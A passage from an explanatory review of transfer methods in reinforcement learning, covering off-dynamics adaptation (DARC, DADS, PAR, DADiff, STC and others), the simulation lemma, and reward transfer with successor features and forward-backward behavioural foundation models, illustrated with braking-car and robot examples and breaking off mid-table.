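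TT-VLA rewards each action by VLAC's estimate of immediate progress, which works provided that VLAC interprets the new scene correctly. VLAC receives images of the same unfamiliar table and lighting as the policy, so a domain shift can corrupt the reward as well as the policy's behaviour. Rewarding immediate progress also penalises useful detours. If a robot has to move a bowl aside to reach a plate, its estimated progress may fall during that move, and TT-VLA would then make the necessary move less likely.

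## How can a policy be trained for dynamics that differ from those it practises in?

Redrawing images and retraining encoders correct what a policy perceives, but a change in dynamics often calls for different actions. A car that correctly recognises a wet road, for example, can still brake too late on it. Domain randomisation can prepare a policy for such a change, but it requires adjustable settings and a good guess at their ranges. Other methods keep a single source domain, collect a limited number of transitions in the target domain, and compare them with source transitions to change what the policy learns from its source experience. These methods assume that both domains have the same states, actions and rewards.

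### How small errors add up

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose also that for every state and action, the source and target dynamics are at most ε = 0.001 apart in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two dynamics assign to the same set of next states. For example, if a skid has a 2 per cent chance in the simulator, its real chance is between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent.

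The effect on the return of a fixed policy follows in three steps:

1. A single step under the target dynamics instead of the source dynamics moves at most 0.001 of the probability to other next states.
2. The values of any two states differ by at most 100, so that step changes the expected return by at most 0.1.
3. The discrepancy can occur at every step, and the discounted steps add up to γ + γ² + … = 99, which gives a total of 9.9.

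In symbols,

| V_target − V_source | ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise proves by summing discounted single-step errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the same error could change the return by at most 0.09 out of 10, or about 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

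If ε rises to 0.01, the bound becomes 99 out of 100 and excludes almost nothing, but the true worst case is milder. For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per step and, only in the target domain, has a small chance at each step of sliding into a ditch, where it earns nothing from then on. A chance of 0.001 lowers its expected return from 100 to 91, and a chance of 0.01 lowers it to about 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound that, like the loss in this example, grows less than proportionally with the error.

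Total variation is also a poor measure of some changes in dynamics. If hard braking always slows a car from 10 metres per second to 9.2 on a dry road and to 9.5 on a wet one, the distance is 1 because the two outcomes never coincide. It would still be 1 if the two speeds were almost equal. The lemma is more useful for showing that a policy can transfer well by keeping to actions that work the same way in both domains, since the only single-step errors that count are those at the states and actions it visits.

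### Changing the reward to avoid the mismatch

In the braking example, the simulated road has a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the real road is wet and has a coefficient of 0.5. Hard braking slows the car by about 0.8 metres per second every tenth of a second in the simulator, but by only 0.5 on the real road. Braking gently enough to keep the wheels turning slows it by, say, 0.3 on both. A policy that learned to brake gently in the simulator could therefore work on the real road too, but the ordinary reward doesn't encourage gentle braking.

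Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, supply that reason by changing the reward in the source domain. Their method, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), starts from two probability distributions over trajectories τ, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. The first describes the trajectories an agent should ideally produce in the target domain:

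p(τ) ∝ p(s₁) · Π P_target(s′ | s, a) · exp( Σ r(s, a) ).

It favours trajectories that the target dynamics make likely and that earn high rewards. An extra point of reward makes a trajectory e, or about 2.7, times as probable. The second distribution describes the trajectories that policy π produces in the source domain:

q(τ) = p(s₁) · Π P_source(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

DARC trains the policy to bring q close to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log q − log p over trajectories from q. The starting-state terms cancel, leaving

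KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q Σ [ r(s, a) + Δr(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s) ] + constant,

where

Δr(s, a, s′) = log P_target(s′ | s, a) − log P_source(s′ | s, a).

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which algorithms such as SAC already reward. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to running such an algorithm in the source domain with Δr added to each reward. Δr is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both domains, and −log 9 (about −2.2) for one that is nine times as likely in the source. Averaged over next states from the source, Δr equals minus the divergence between the two dynamics, so its average is never positive.

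### Estimating the correction with two classifiers

DARC does not have to know either set of dynamics. It trains one classifier to estimate the probability c(s, a, s′) that a complete transition came from the target data, and another to estimate the probability c(s, a) from the state and action alone. Bayes' rule then gives

Δr = log [ c(s, a, s′) / (1 − c(s, a, s′)) ] − log [ c(s, a) / (1 − c(s, a)) ].

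Suppose the full classifier gives a transition a probability of 0.1 of coming from the target domain, while the state-action classifier gives 0.5. The first term is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 and the second is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the correction is about −2.2. The state and action are equally common in both data sets, but the next state looks more typical of the simulator. If both classifiers give 0.1, the terms cancel and the correction is zero. The agent may have spent little time in that situation in the target domain, which is not evidence that the dynamics differ there. Performance fell considerably when Eysenbach and colleagues removed the state-action classifier.

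Training alternates between the domains. In the main experiments, the agent takes one step in the target for every ten in the source. Both classifiers learn from transitions from the two domains, with noise added to their inputs so that they do not memorise the few target examples. The policy learns only from source transitions with corrected rewards, and the method uses no rewards from the target.

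### What the guarantee requires

Let δ be the difference between the best target policy's returns in the two domains. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest corrected return in the source falls short of the best possible target return by at most 2δ, counting the entropy bonus. If the best target policy earns 80 in the target and 75 in the source, DARC's policy should earn at least about 70 in the target. The theorem assumes exact corrections and a perfectly optimised policy, which no finite training run provides.

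The size of δ depends on the direction of transfer. The best policy for wet roads drives carefully and will probably earn about the same reward in a dry simulator, so δ is small. But the best policy for dry roads brakes late and would crash in a wet simulator. This makes δ large, so the guarantee is weak for a policy that practises in the wet before driving in the dry.

The derivation also requires every transition that is possible in the target domain to be possible in the source domain. A noiseless simulator of dry conditions violates this, because hard braking there never reduces speed by only 0.5 metres per second. Eysenbach and colleagues call the need for sufficiently random source dynamics their method's main limitation. They suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators.

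### Robots with a broken joint

The main experiments use three simulated robots: an arm with seven joints (the reacher), a two-legged runner (the half cheetah) and a four-legged walker (the ant). All of each robot's joints work in the source domain, but one is disabled in the target domain. In a fourth task, the half cheetah earns rewards for running in either direction, but an obstacle in the target domain blocks the easier, backward direction.

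Policies trained only in the source did much worse in the target than policies trained in the target. DARC matched or beat the final performance of direct target training on three of the four tasks, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. However, fine-tuning, which continues training the source policy in the target, did as well as DARC on the broken reacher and the broken half cheetah. On the reacher, even training from scratch in the target worked quite well with ten times as many network updates per transition. The ant provides stronger evidence for DARC, as methods that learned a model of the dynamics also did poorly there.

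In a further run on the reacher, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the correction for the first 100,000 steps without adding it to the reward. It fell steadily as the agent learned to rely on the joint that would be broken in the target. Once they added it, the agent changed its strategy, and after about a million steps the average correction was zero. DARC worked best on tasks like this one, which the agent can complete in several ways, at least one of which also works in the target.

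The correction can also account for the conditions that end an episode. A simulated humanoid practised in a source environment where falling had no consequences, but a fall ended the episode in the target environment. Although the task reward was always zero, the agent learned to stay upright for nearly all of the 300 steps, because continuing after a fall was possible only in the source.

### When the simulator cannot produce the target's transitions

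Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, drop the requirement that the source cover every target transition. Subtracting reward can steer an agent away from misleading simulator transitions, but the agent cannot learn from this what hard braking does on a wet road if the simulator never produces those transitions. Their method, DADS, changes the training data in three stages.

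It first picks source transitions more often if they resemble the target. Each has the weight

w = ( P_target / P_source )^(1/(1+m)),

where the two probabilities are those of its next state and m limits how far the selection departs from the original data. With m = 1, a transition nine times as likely in the source gets a weight of 1/3, compared with 1 for an equally likely one. The second stage, called MixUp, blends each selected source transition with a target transition:

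x_mix = λ · x_source + (1 − λ) · x_target,

where x contains the state, action, reward and next state, and λ is a random number, usually close to 0 or 1. DADS then trains DARC's pair of classifiers on the modified data and corrects the rewards.

If the same braking slows a car from 10 to 9.2 metres per second in the simulator and from 10 to 9.5 on a wet road, an equal blend of the two transitions ends at 9.35. Neither road would produce that speed, but it is closer to the wet-road result than the simulator's 9.2 is. Blending unrelated transitions can produce physically impossible steps. Van and colleagues reduce this risk by first selecting similar source transitions.

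Van and colleagues tested DADS on four simulated robots with noise added to each next state. The source and target noise ranges had a large, medium or small overlap, giving twelve tasks. DARC's performance dropped sharply as the overlap shrank. DADS beat fine-tuning in the nine tasks that didn't use the half cheetah. On the half cheetah, fine-tuning did as well as DADS at large and medium overlap and better at small overlap. Van and colleagues suggest that this robot transfers easily because its episodes never end in a fall. Adding noise isolates the problem of missing transitions, but few faults in real simulators resemble it.

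### When different outcomes are equally good

A large difference in dynamics need not matter to the task. If a gust leaves the real car ten centimetres to the left of its simulated position, DARC may penalise the transition heavily even though both positions are safe. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a gridworld whose layout differs between the domains, so that particular moves from four positions lead to different next states. DARC penalised these moves so heavily that the agent stayed stuck in a room, although the next states had similar values in the target domain.

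The paper's own method, VGDF, compares values instead of probabilities. As *ODRL* (2024) describes it, VGDF trains several models of the target dynamics to predict where a source state and action would lead in the target. It keeps the source transition if the actual next state has a value similar to those of the predicted ones. It would therefore keep the transition with the gust but discard one with a brake failure. Because the value estimates are still being learned, the filter can discard useful transitions early in training.

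### When the same commands lead somewhere else

Suppose a worn linkage turns the real car's wheels by only 80 per cent of the commanded angle. To follow a bend, the simulated car needs a command of 5 degrees and the real one 6.25. Every steering command has a different effect in the two domains, so a policy trained with DARC cannot avoid the mismatch without leaving the road. Despite the penalty, it may learn to command 5 degrees, which keeps the simulated car on the bend but makes the real one run wide.

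In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that DARC makes a policy's source trajectories resemble the best target trajectories, but the same policy can produce different trajectories in the target. In one test, they reversed the broken-robot experiment by freezing the joint in the source but not in the target. DARC's ant policy received noticeably less reward in the target than in the source. The best target policy presumably uses the extra joint and would do worse in the source, where that joint is frozen, so DARC's guarantee is weak here.

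DARAIL records the sequence of states that DARC's policy visits in the source domain, then trains a new policy to learn the actions that reproduce this sequence under the target dynamics. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a pair of consecutive states came from the new policy instead of the recording. The new policy receives the imitation reward −log D, which increases as D falls, so it is rewarded for producing state pairs that resemble the recorded ones.

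Because target experience is scarce, the new policy also trains mostly in the source. Let ρ = P_target(s′ | s, a) / P_source(s′ | s, a) be the likelihood ratio for a source transition. Its training reward is

R = (1 − ρ)(−log D) + ρ · r.

If the transition is equally likely in both domains, ρ is 1 and the policy receives the true reward r. If the transition could not happen in the target domain, ρ is 0 and the policy receives only the imitation reward. A ρ of 9 would multiply the true reward by 9 and the imitation reward by −8, so errors in ρ can have large effects. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that weighting by ρ is often numerically unstable, and it performed poorly in their experiments.

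During imitation, DARAIL takes one target step for every 100 source steps and uses no target rewards. Guo and colleagues report that it outperformed DARC on four simulated robots with frozen actions, altered gravity or altered density. DARAIL needs additional target data for its second stage, but it still outperformed DARC when DARC was given the same amount.

### Measuring the mismatch in a latent space

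DARC's log ratio has no lower limit, because it falls towards minus infinity as a transition becomes impossible in the target. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, replace it with a prediction error. Their method, PAR, calculates its penalty as follows:

1. On target transitions only, train a state encoder f and a second encoder g that takes f(s) and the action a and predicts the code of the next state. The loss is ‖ g(f(s), a) − f(s′) ‖².
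2. For a source transition (s, a, r, s′), calculate g(f(s), a). This approximates the code of the state that the action would have led to in the target.
3. Calculate f(s′), the code of the state that the source actually produced.
4. Subtract the squared distance between the two codes from the reward:

r̂ = r − β · ‖ g(f(s), a) − f(s′) ‖².

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the code is the car's speed. After hard braking from 10 metres per second, encoders trained on the wet road predict 9.5, while the simulator produces 9.2. With β = 2, the penalty is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. Gentle braking has the same effect on both roads, so it incurs no penalty.

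PAR uses the codes only to calculate the penalty, and its policy still receives the original state, unlike LUSR's. PAR also trains its policy on transitions from both domains and uses the target domain's rewards, which DARC does not.

Lyu and colleagues prove a lower bound on target performance that depends on the difference between what can be inferred about the latent code from next states in the two domains. The proof assumes that every state-action pair has a unique code. Like the simulation lemma, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². It uses a divergence between probability distributions, whereas the algorithm uses a squared distance. The bound motivates the penalty but does not guarantee that a particular β will work.

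The experiments altered four simulated robots by restricting their joints or changing the size of their limbs, which gave eight tasks. Each method had a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. PAR did best on six tasks, beat fine-tuning on seven and beat training on the target data alone on all eight. Its average penalty fell during training, apparently because the agent moved towards transitions with matching dynamics. DARC's penalty fell to nearly zero on one of the two tasks examined and grew large on the other. The best β varied between tasks, and Lyu and colleagues had to choose it by hand.

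### Random dynamics and diffusion models

A large prediction error can come from a bad prediction or from an unpredictable outcome. If wind makes the car's next position partly random in both domains, g predicts something like the average code, so PAR penalises gusts even when the wind is identical. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a diffusion model, a network that learns a whole distribution by removing noise from data in many small steps.

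DADiff trains a network on target transitions to estimate how much noise ε someone has added to a next state, given the noisy state, the previous state and the action. For a source transition, it adds known noise at K different strengths and sums the network's errors:

d(s, a, s′) = Σ_k w_k · ‖ ε − ε_target(s′_k, s, a, k) ‖²,

where s′_k is the next state with noise of strength k, ε_target is the network's estimate, and w_k is a fixed weight. Say the simulated car reaches 9.2 metres per second after hard braking and DADiff adds 0.1, giving 9.3. A network trained on the wet road, where the speed would be 9.5, estimates the noise as −0.2 and is wrong by 0.3. For gentle braking it would recover the noise correctly.

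One version, DADiff-modify, subtracts λd from the reward, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The other, DADiff-select, leaves rewards unchanged and uses only the source transitions with the smallest d to train the value estimates. Neither version fully solves the problem of randomness. When the target's outcomes vary, even an ideal network cannot separate that variation from the added noise, so d stays above zero even when the dynamics match.

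Chen and colleagues tested the methods under randomness by adding noise to the actions in two of the broken-joint tasks. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Noise level | Hopper, DADiff-modify | Hopper, PAR | Walker, DADiff-modify | Walker, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,582 | 2,623 | 3,390 | 2,943 |
| 0.01 | 2,591 | 2,398 | 2,879 | 2,374 |
| 0.02 | 2,516 | 2,329 | 2,813 | 2,826 |
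| 0.03 | 2,574 | 2,406 | 3,177 | 1,614 |

With the one-legged hopper, DADiff-modify kept nearly all of its return, while PAR lost about a tenth. The walker results are erratic. PAR did badly at the highest noise level but slightly better than DADiff-modify at a noise level of 0.02, and the standard deviations across runs range from about 460 to 1,070.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on sixteen tasks with altered joints, limbs, friction or gravity, giving each method the same budget as in PAR's experiments. They report an average improvement of 8.7 per cent for DADiff-modify but do not say which method it improved on. Reward penalties of every kind did poorly on three tasks: a half cheetah without thighs, a hopper with a big head and a hopper with changed friction. On these three tasks, DADiff-select did about as well as VGDF, which took more than three times as long to train.

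In two of these tasks, selection left more low-reward transitions in the training data than the penalties did. Chen and colleagues suggest that such transitions help the agent learn what to avoid. All sixteen tasks are simulations, so the results do not show how well any of these methods works on a real robot.

### Learning from logs

All the methods above let the agent act in both domains, at least occasionally. Sometimes an engineer has only offline data, such as a large log from an old machine and a small one from its replacement. Even when the dynamics don't change, a policy trained offline may choose actions that never appear in the logs and whose values the network badly overestimates. Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the logged actions.

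There are four ways to handle a transition that is nine times as likely in the source as in the target. Filtering discards it. Reweighting counts it as a ninth of a transition. A penalty like DARC's subtracts about 2.2, the natural log of nine, from its reward. The fourth way is to correct the transition so that it agrees with the target dynamics.

Wen et al. (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the first route. Their method, IGDF, trains a network to score how well source transitions fit the target and keeps only those that score well. They report that IGDF, using a tenth of the target data, reached 89.2 per cent of the performance that leading methods achieved with all of it.

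Lyu and colleagues also tested PAR with source logs, still allowing 100,000 live steps in the target. They added a term that keeps the policy close to the logged source actions, and PAR did best in 17 of 24 cases. For a half cheetah without thighs and a log that included expert behaviour, PAR scored 10,517 and the next best method scored 2,740. But for a walker without its right thigh and a log of mixed quality from an agent's training, PAR scored 1,249, while H2O, which reweights source transitions using domain classifiers, scored 4,254.

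### Correcting the logged action

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) takes the fourth route. Its method, STC, assumes that a source log contains useful movements paired with the wrong commands. In the steering example, STC would keep the simulated car's path around the bend and change the logged command from 5 to 6.25 degrees.

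STC first trains three models on the target log: an inverse model and a forward model like ILA's, but for states instead of latent vectors, and a reward model. For each source transition, it then takes these steps:

1. Use the inverse model to find the action â that would have produced the same movement in the target.
2. Adjust the reward for the new action, by r̂ = r + α · ∇r · (â − a), where ∇r is the reward model's slope with respect to the action and α scales the adjustment.
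3. Use the forward model to calculate how badly the old action and the new one each predict the recorded next state.
4. Accept the correction if the new error is less than λ times the old one. Otherwise keep the original transition.

The final step protects against an inverse model that has learned too little. But Yan and colleagues set λ to 1 or 5, and at 5 a correction can pass the test even if it makes the error almost five times as large. STC also has no good way to handle movements that are impossible in the target. No command makes a car on a wet road lose 0.8 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so such a transition stays in the training data whether or not STC alters it.

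The experiments used logs from four simulated robots as source data and 5,000 transitions from altered versions of those robots as target data. The table averages the published scores over twelve tasks for each kind of change. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Treatment of source data | Changed gravity | Changed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Mixed in unchanged | 22.0 | 34.5 |
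| DARA | Rewards penalised using classifiers | 22.2 | 33.7 |
| IGDF | Filtered by learned scores | 20.7 | 34.3 |
| OTDF (2025) | Filtered by optimal transport | 32.0 | 36.1 |
| STC | Actions and rewards corrected | 38.5 | 48.6 |

DARA and IGDF did no better than mixing the two logs without adaptation. Yan and colleagues suspect that 5,000 transitions are too few to train reliable classifiers, which would explain DARA's result. OTDF, which uses optimal transport to keep the source transitions that closely match target ones, had a clear advantage when gravity changed but little when the body changed. STC had the best score in 18 of the 24 tasks. The comparison includes no policy trained on the 5,000 target transitions alone, so we can't tell from it how much the source data contributed.

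The theory behind STC supports the method less strongly than these scores do. Yan and colleagues bound the gap between the corrected data and the target dynamics by κ + ε, where ε bounds the original gap and κ is an error due to the inverse model. This bound is never smaller than ε, so it doesn't prove that correction brings the data closer to the target dynamics.

STC also did worse than simply mixing the unchanged logs on some tasks, including two of the three with a changed half cheetah. More target data can remove its advantage. When Yan and colleagues used 100,000 target transitions instead of 5,000, STC still led in three of the four settings they tested. In the fourth, a walker with a changed body, STC's score rose from 56.7 to 67.4, but the score for simple mixing rose from 31.5 to 75.6.

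## What can be reused when the reward changes?

DARC, PAR and STC help a policy work under new dynamics, but they assume that the old reward still applies. A reward shift changes what the agent should pursue while leaving the dynamics the same. For example, the car's passengers began to care more about comfort, and the penalty for hard braking rose from 1 point to 4. A fixed policy that receives only the camera image and the speed cannot suit both the old and the new preferences, because neither input shows which preferences apply.

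### One policy for every task

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that benchmarks should be designed so that a single policy can be optimal in every training and test task. Image classification satisfies a similar rule almost automatically, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. Changing the background textures in CoinRun also satisfies the rule, because the best action stays the same.

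In Irpan and Song's main example of a violation, a simulated robot observes only the current positions and velocities of its joints, so it cannot tell strong gravity from weak gravity, although the two require different actions. They propose giving the policy the missing information, either directly or through a history of states and actions.

A history works for gravity because gravity affects how the robot moves. It does not work for the passengers' preferences unless it includes rewards, because the same driving produces the same states whatever the passengers want. The information has to reach the agent in some other form:

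- a goal input, such as the coordinates of a destination;
- an instruction, such as "drive gently";
- a few rewarded examples, from which the agent can infer what pays;
- the reward function itself, such as "lose 1 point per second and 4 per hard braking".

The agent must also have learned to use this information. If a car's comfort setting stayed at 1 throughout training, changing it to 4 may have no useful effect, just as the unused weather input produced arbitrary steering in the earlier example.

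### Successor features

An agent that knows what each of its policies will bring about can work out what those policies are worth under a new reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w.

The features φ describe what happens in a transition, and the weights w state how much each feature is worth. For an agent that collects objects, φ could be (1, 0) when it picks up a can, (0, 1) when it picks up a hat and (0, 0) otherwise. Substituting this reward into the expected return of policy π gives

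Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + … ] = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w = ψ^π(s, a) · w,

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of successive transitions. The weights come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. The vector ψ^π, called the successor features, contains the expected discounted total of each feature. It depends on the dynamics and the policy but not on the weights.

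Suppose policy A has successor features (8, 2) at the start, meaning 8 cans and 2 hats, and policy B has (3, 7). If only cans earn reward, the weights are (1, 0), so A is worth 8 and B is worth 3. If the weights change to (0.2, 0.8), A is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, and B is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.2. The agent can switch to B without further practice.

It can also find the new weights quickly. One rewarded can and one rewarded hat are enough here if the rewards contain no noise, and with more features the agent can use linear regression. Learning ψ takes longer, but existing methods for learning values can do it, because ψ satisfies the usual recursive equation with features in place of rewards:

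ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′)) ].

### Combining old policies

Choosing between A and B once, at the start, wastes some of what the agent knows. Generalised policy improvement makes the comparison again in every state. It calculates the value of each action under each old policy and takes the action with the highest value overall:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a).

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for cans and 0.4 for hats, and discounting is negligible. At the start, A is worth 5.6 and B is worth 4.6, so the agent follows A. After it has picked up two cans, continuing with A would collect another 6 cans and 2 hats, worth 4.4. If following B from there would still collect 3 cans and 7 hats, B is worth 4.6, and the agent switches. Its total will be at least 1.2 + 4.6 = 5.8, which is more than it would have earned by following either policy from start to finish.

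Barreto and colleagues prove that if the value estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, it falls short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The combined policy may still be far from the best policy for the new reward. For example, if the new reward subtracts a point per hat, A scores 8 − 2 = 6, but an agent trained for that reward might have avoided the hats.

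A second theorem limits this loss. If each old policy is optimal for its own weights w_j, then for new weights w,

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε ),

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. Take γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, no estimation error, and old policies that are optimal for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For new weights of (0.9, 0.1), the nearest old weights are 0.14 away, so the loss is at most 2.8, while no policy could earn more than about 9.1. For (0.5, 0.5), the bound is 14 and the highest conceivable return is about 7, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is useful mainly when the agent has already solved a similar task.

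Barreto and colleagues tested successor features in a simulated building of four rooms, where the values of three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies less systematically. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. That test was relatively easy because the designers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, and the new rewards depended on those distances.

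Designers can't always specify suitable features. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) use the rewards of earlier tasks as the features. Each successor feature is then an ordinary action value, the return one policy would earn on one of those tasks. They report very good policies on new tasks almost immediately in a three-dimensional game with first-person images.

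### Forward-backward representations

An agent may have plenty of experience without any rewards to use as features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, prepare for later rewards using reward-free transitions alone. They begin with the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′), the expected discounted time that policy π will spend in state s′ after action a in state s. For a reward that depends only on the state,

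Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. Storing M for every policy and every pair of states is impossible in any large environment, so they approximate it with two networks, F (forward) and B (backward):

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data. The vector z stands for a task and also selects the policy π_z for it. Once somebody specifies a reward, the agent takes two steps:

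1. Calculate z = E[ r(s) B(s) ], averaging over states from the training data.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

Substituting the approximation of M into the formula for Q gives exactly F(s, a, z) · z. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which is the condition for an optimal policy. This condition must hold for many values of z at once, so training samples them at random. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this "pseudo reward-free" because the networks are still trained on artificial tasks.

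If the task is to reach one place and avoid another, the agent can set z = B(goal) − λB(hazard), where λ weights the hazard. Suppose the goal has the code (1, 0), the hazard has (0, 1), and λ is 0.5, so z = (1, −0.5). If F is (0.9, 0.8) for turning left and (0.7, 0.1) for turning right, the scores F·z are 0.5 and 0.65. The agent therefore turns right, spending less time at the goal but much less at the hazard.

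Touati and Ollivier demonstrated the method in mazes, in the game Ms. Pac-Man and on a simulated robot arm. Vectors of about 100 numbers were enough for navigation, although the agent tended to blur rewards that were close together.

Researchers now call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that can produce near-optimal policies for any reward in a given environment with little or no further computation. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the idea to a humanoid robot, using reward-free practice in a simulator and recordings of human movement. Papers call this zero-shot because the policy receives no training after the reward is specified. But only the reward is new, since the agent has already trained on transitions from the same environment, as the definition in *Exploration and Online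 Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) requires.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

Touati and Ollivier prove that the policies are optimal for every reward if training is perfect. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show that perfect training requires the vectors to have at least as many numbers as the environment has combinations of state and action. A grid with 100 squares and four actions needs 400 numbers, and a robot with continuous movements would need infinitely many. With shorter vectors, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values.

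Training is also circular, because F and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence does not apply, which leaves open whether the method converges. In a problem with just three states, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 updates.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data, then chooses the actions with the highest value under that policy. This removes the circularity but gives only one step of improvement over that policy, which will be too little for some tasks. In tests on ten groups of simulated tasks, one-step FB beat the original in eight. The average gain is 24 per cent in the abstract but a factor of 1.4 in the results table, which matches the mean of the ten ratios. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a four-legged robot but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged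 walker, where another method, ICVF, scored 619.

### Rewards the features miss

A behavioural foundation model approximates a new reward as a weighted sum of features it has already learned. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if the reward is exactly such a sum, ordinary regression recovers it and the agent then retrieves an optimal policy. Otherwise, the agent optimises a different reward from the one it was given.

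Suppose a bus has features for elapsed time and hard braking, and the operator deducts 4 points each time the bus brakes hard, but only when passengers are standing. If passengers stand half the time, however the bus is driven, regression gives a penalty of 2 points every time the bus brakes hard. The bus will then be too cautious when everyone is seated and too rough when people are standing. In the extreme case, the reward is uncorrelated with every feature, and the model treats it as zero.

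The resulting loss depends on the horizon. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues extend their bound to arbitrary rewards by adding the largest gap between the true reward and its approximation, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the largest gap is 0.1 per step, this adds 2 to the bound.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that features trained to predict the next latent state can collapse into duplicates of one another, which leads to poor results on new rewards. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct made the method competitive with more complicated ones.

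Poor data coverage causes a different failure. If a car has never visited the garage and the new reward is 1 point for being there, every stored state has a reward of zero. The average of r(s)B(s) is then zero, so all actions score the same. Specifying the garage as a target state removes the need for this average, but the networks have never learned how to get there.

### Searching for a better policy

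Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether these models already contain better policies than the ones they retrieve. They kept the policy network fixed and used rewards from a few episodes in the environment to search for a better vector z, which has hundreds of numbers, compared with millions of weights in the network.

The first method, ReLA, starts from the model's value estimate and trains a small network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the features don't capture. ReLA then adjusts z to raise the combined estimate. The second method, LoLA, tries several vectors near z from the same starting state, adds up the true rewards each earns over the next 100 or 250 steps, and moves z towards the vectors that did better than the rest.

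Across 64 simulated tasks and four pretrained models, the methods improved on the retrieved policies by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, but it has to return the environment to arbitrary earlier states, which is generally possible only in a simulator. ReLA does not need to do this, but its performance sometimes dropped at first. Fine-tuning the whole policy network performed worse, and on the humanoid it destroyed the existing skills within a few updates and did not recover them quickly.

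Sikchi and colleagues also searched for z over three million training steps, once with the true reward and once with the model's approximation of it. The true reward consistently gave better policies. This supports the explanation that the models can often produce a suitable behaviour but lose part of the task when they convert the reward into z.

### When the dynamics change too

Successor features and forward-backward representations can be reused when the reward changes because the consequences of each action stay the same. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, show that if the training data mix several sets of dynamics without identifying them, the forward representation learns an average of their consequences. In a room whose door is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the resulting policy can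 lead the agent into a wall.

Belief-FB gives F another input, a code h for the current dynamics. A transformer computes h from a short series of transitions without rewards. Rotation-FB also draws z from directions close to h during training, so that policies for different dynamics interfere less.

The table gives scores under dynamics that did not occur in training. Four Rooms and Point Mass change the wall layout, Ant Wind changes the wind direction on a four-legged robot, and Scene lowers friction from the training range of 0.4–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. HILP is a behavioural foundation model that builds its features from the number of steps between states.

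| Method | Four Rooms | Point Mass | Ant Wind | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 | 0.30 |
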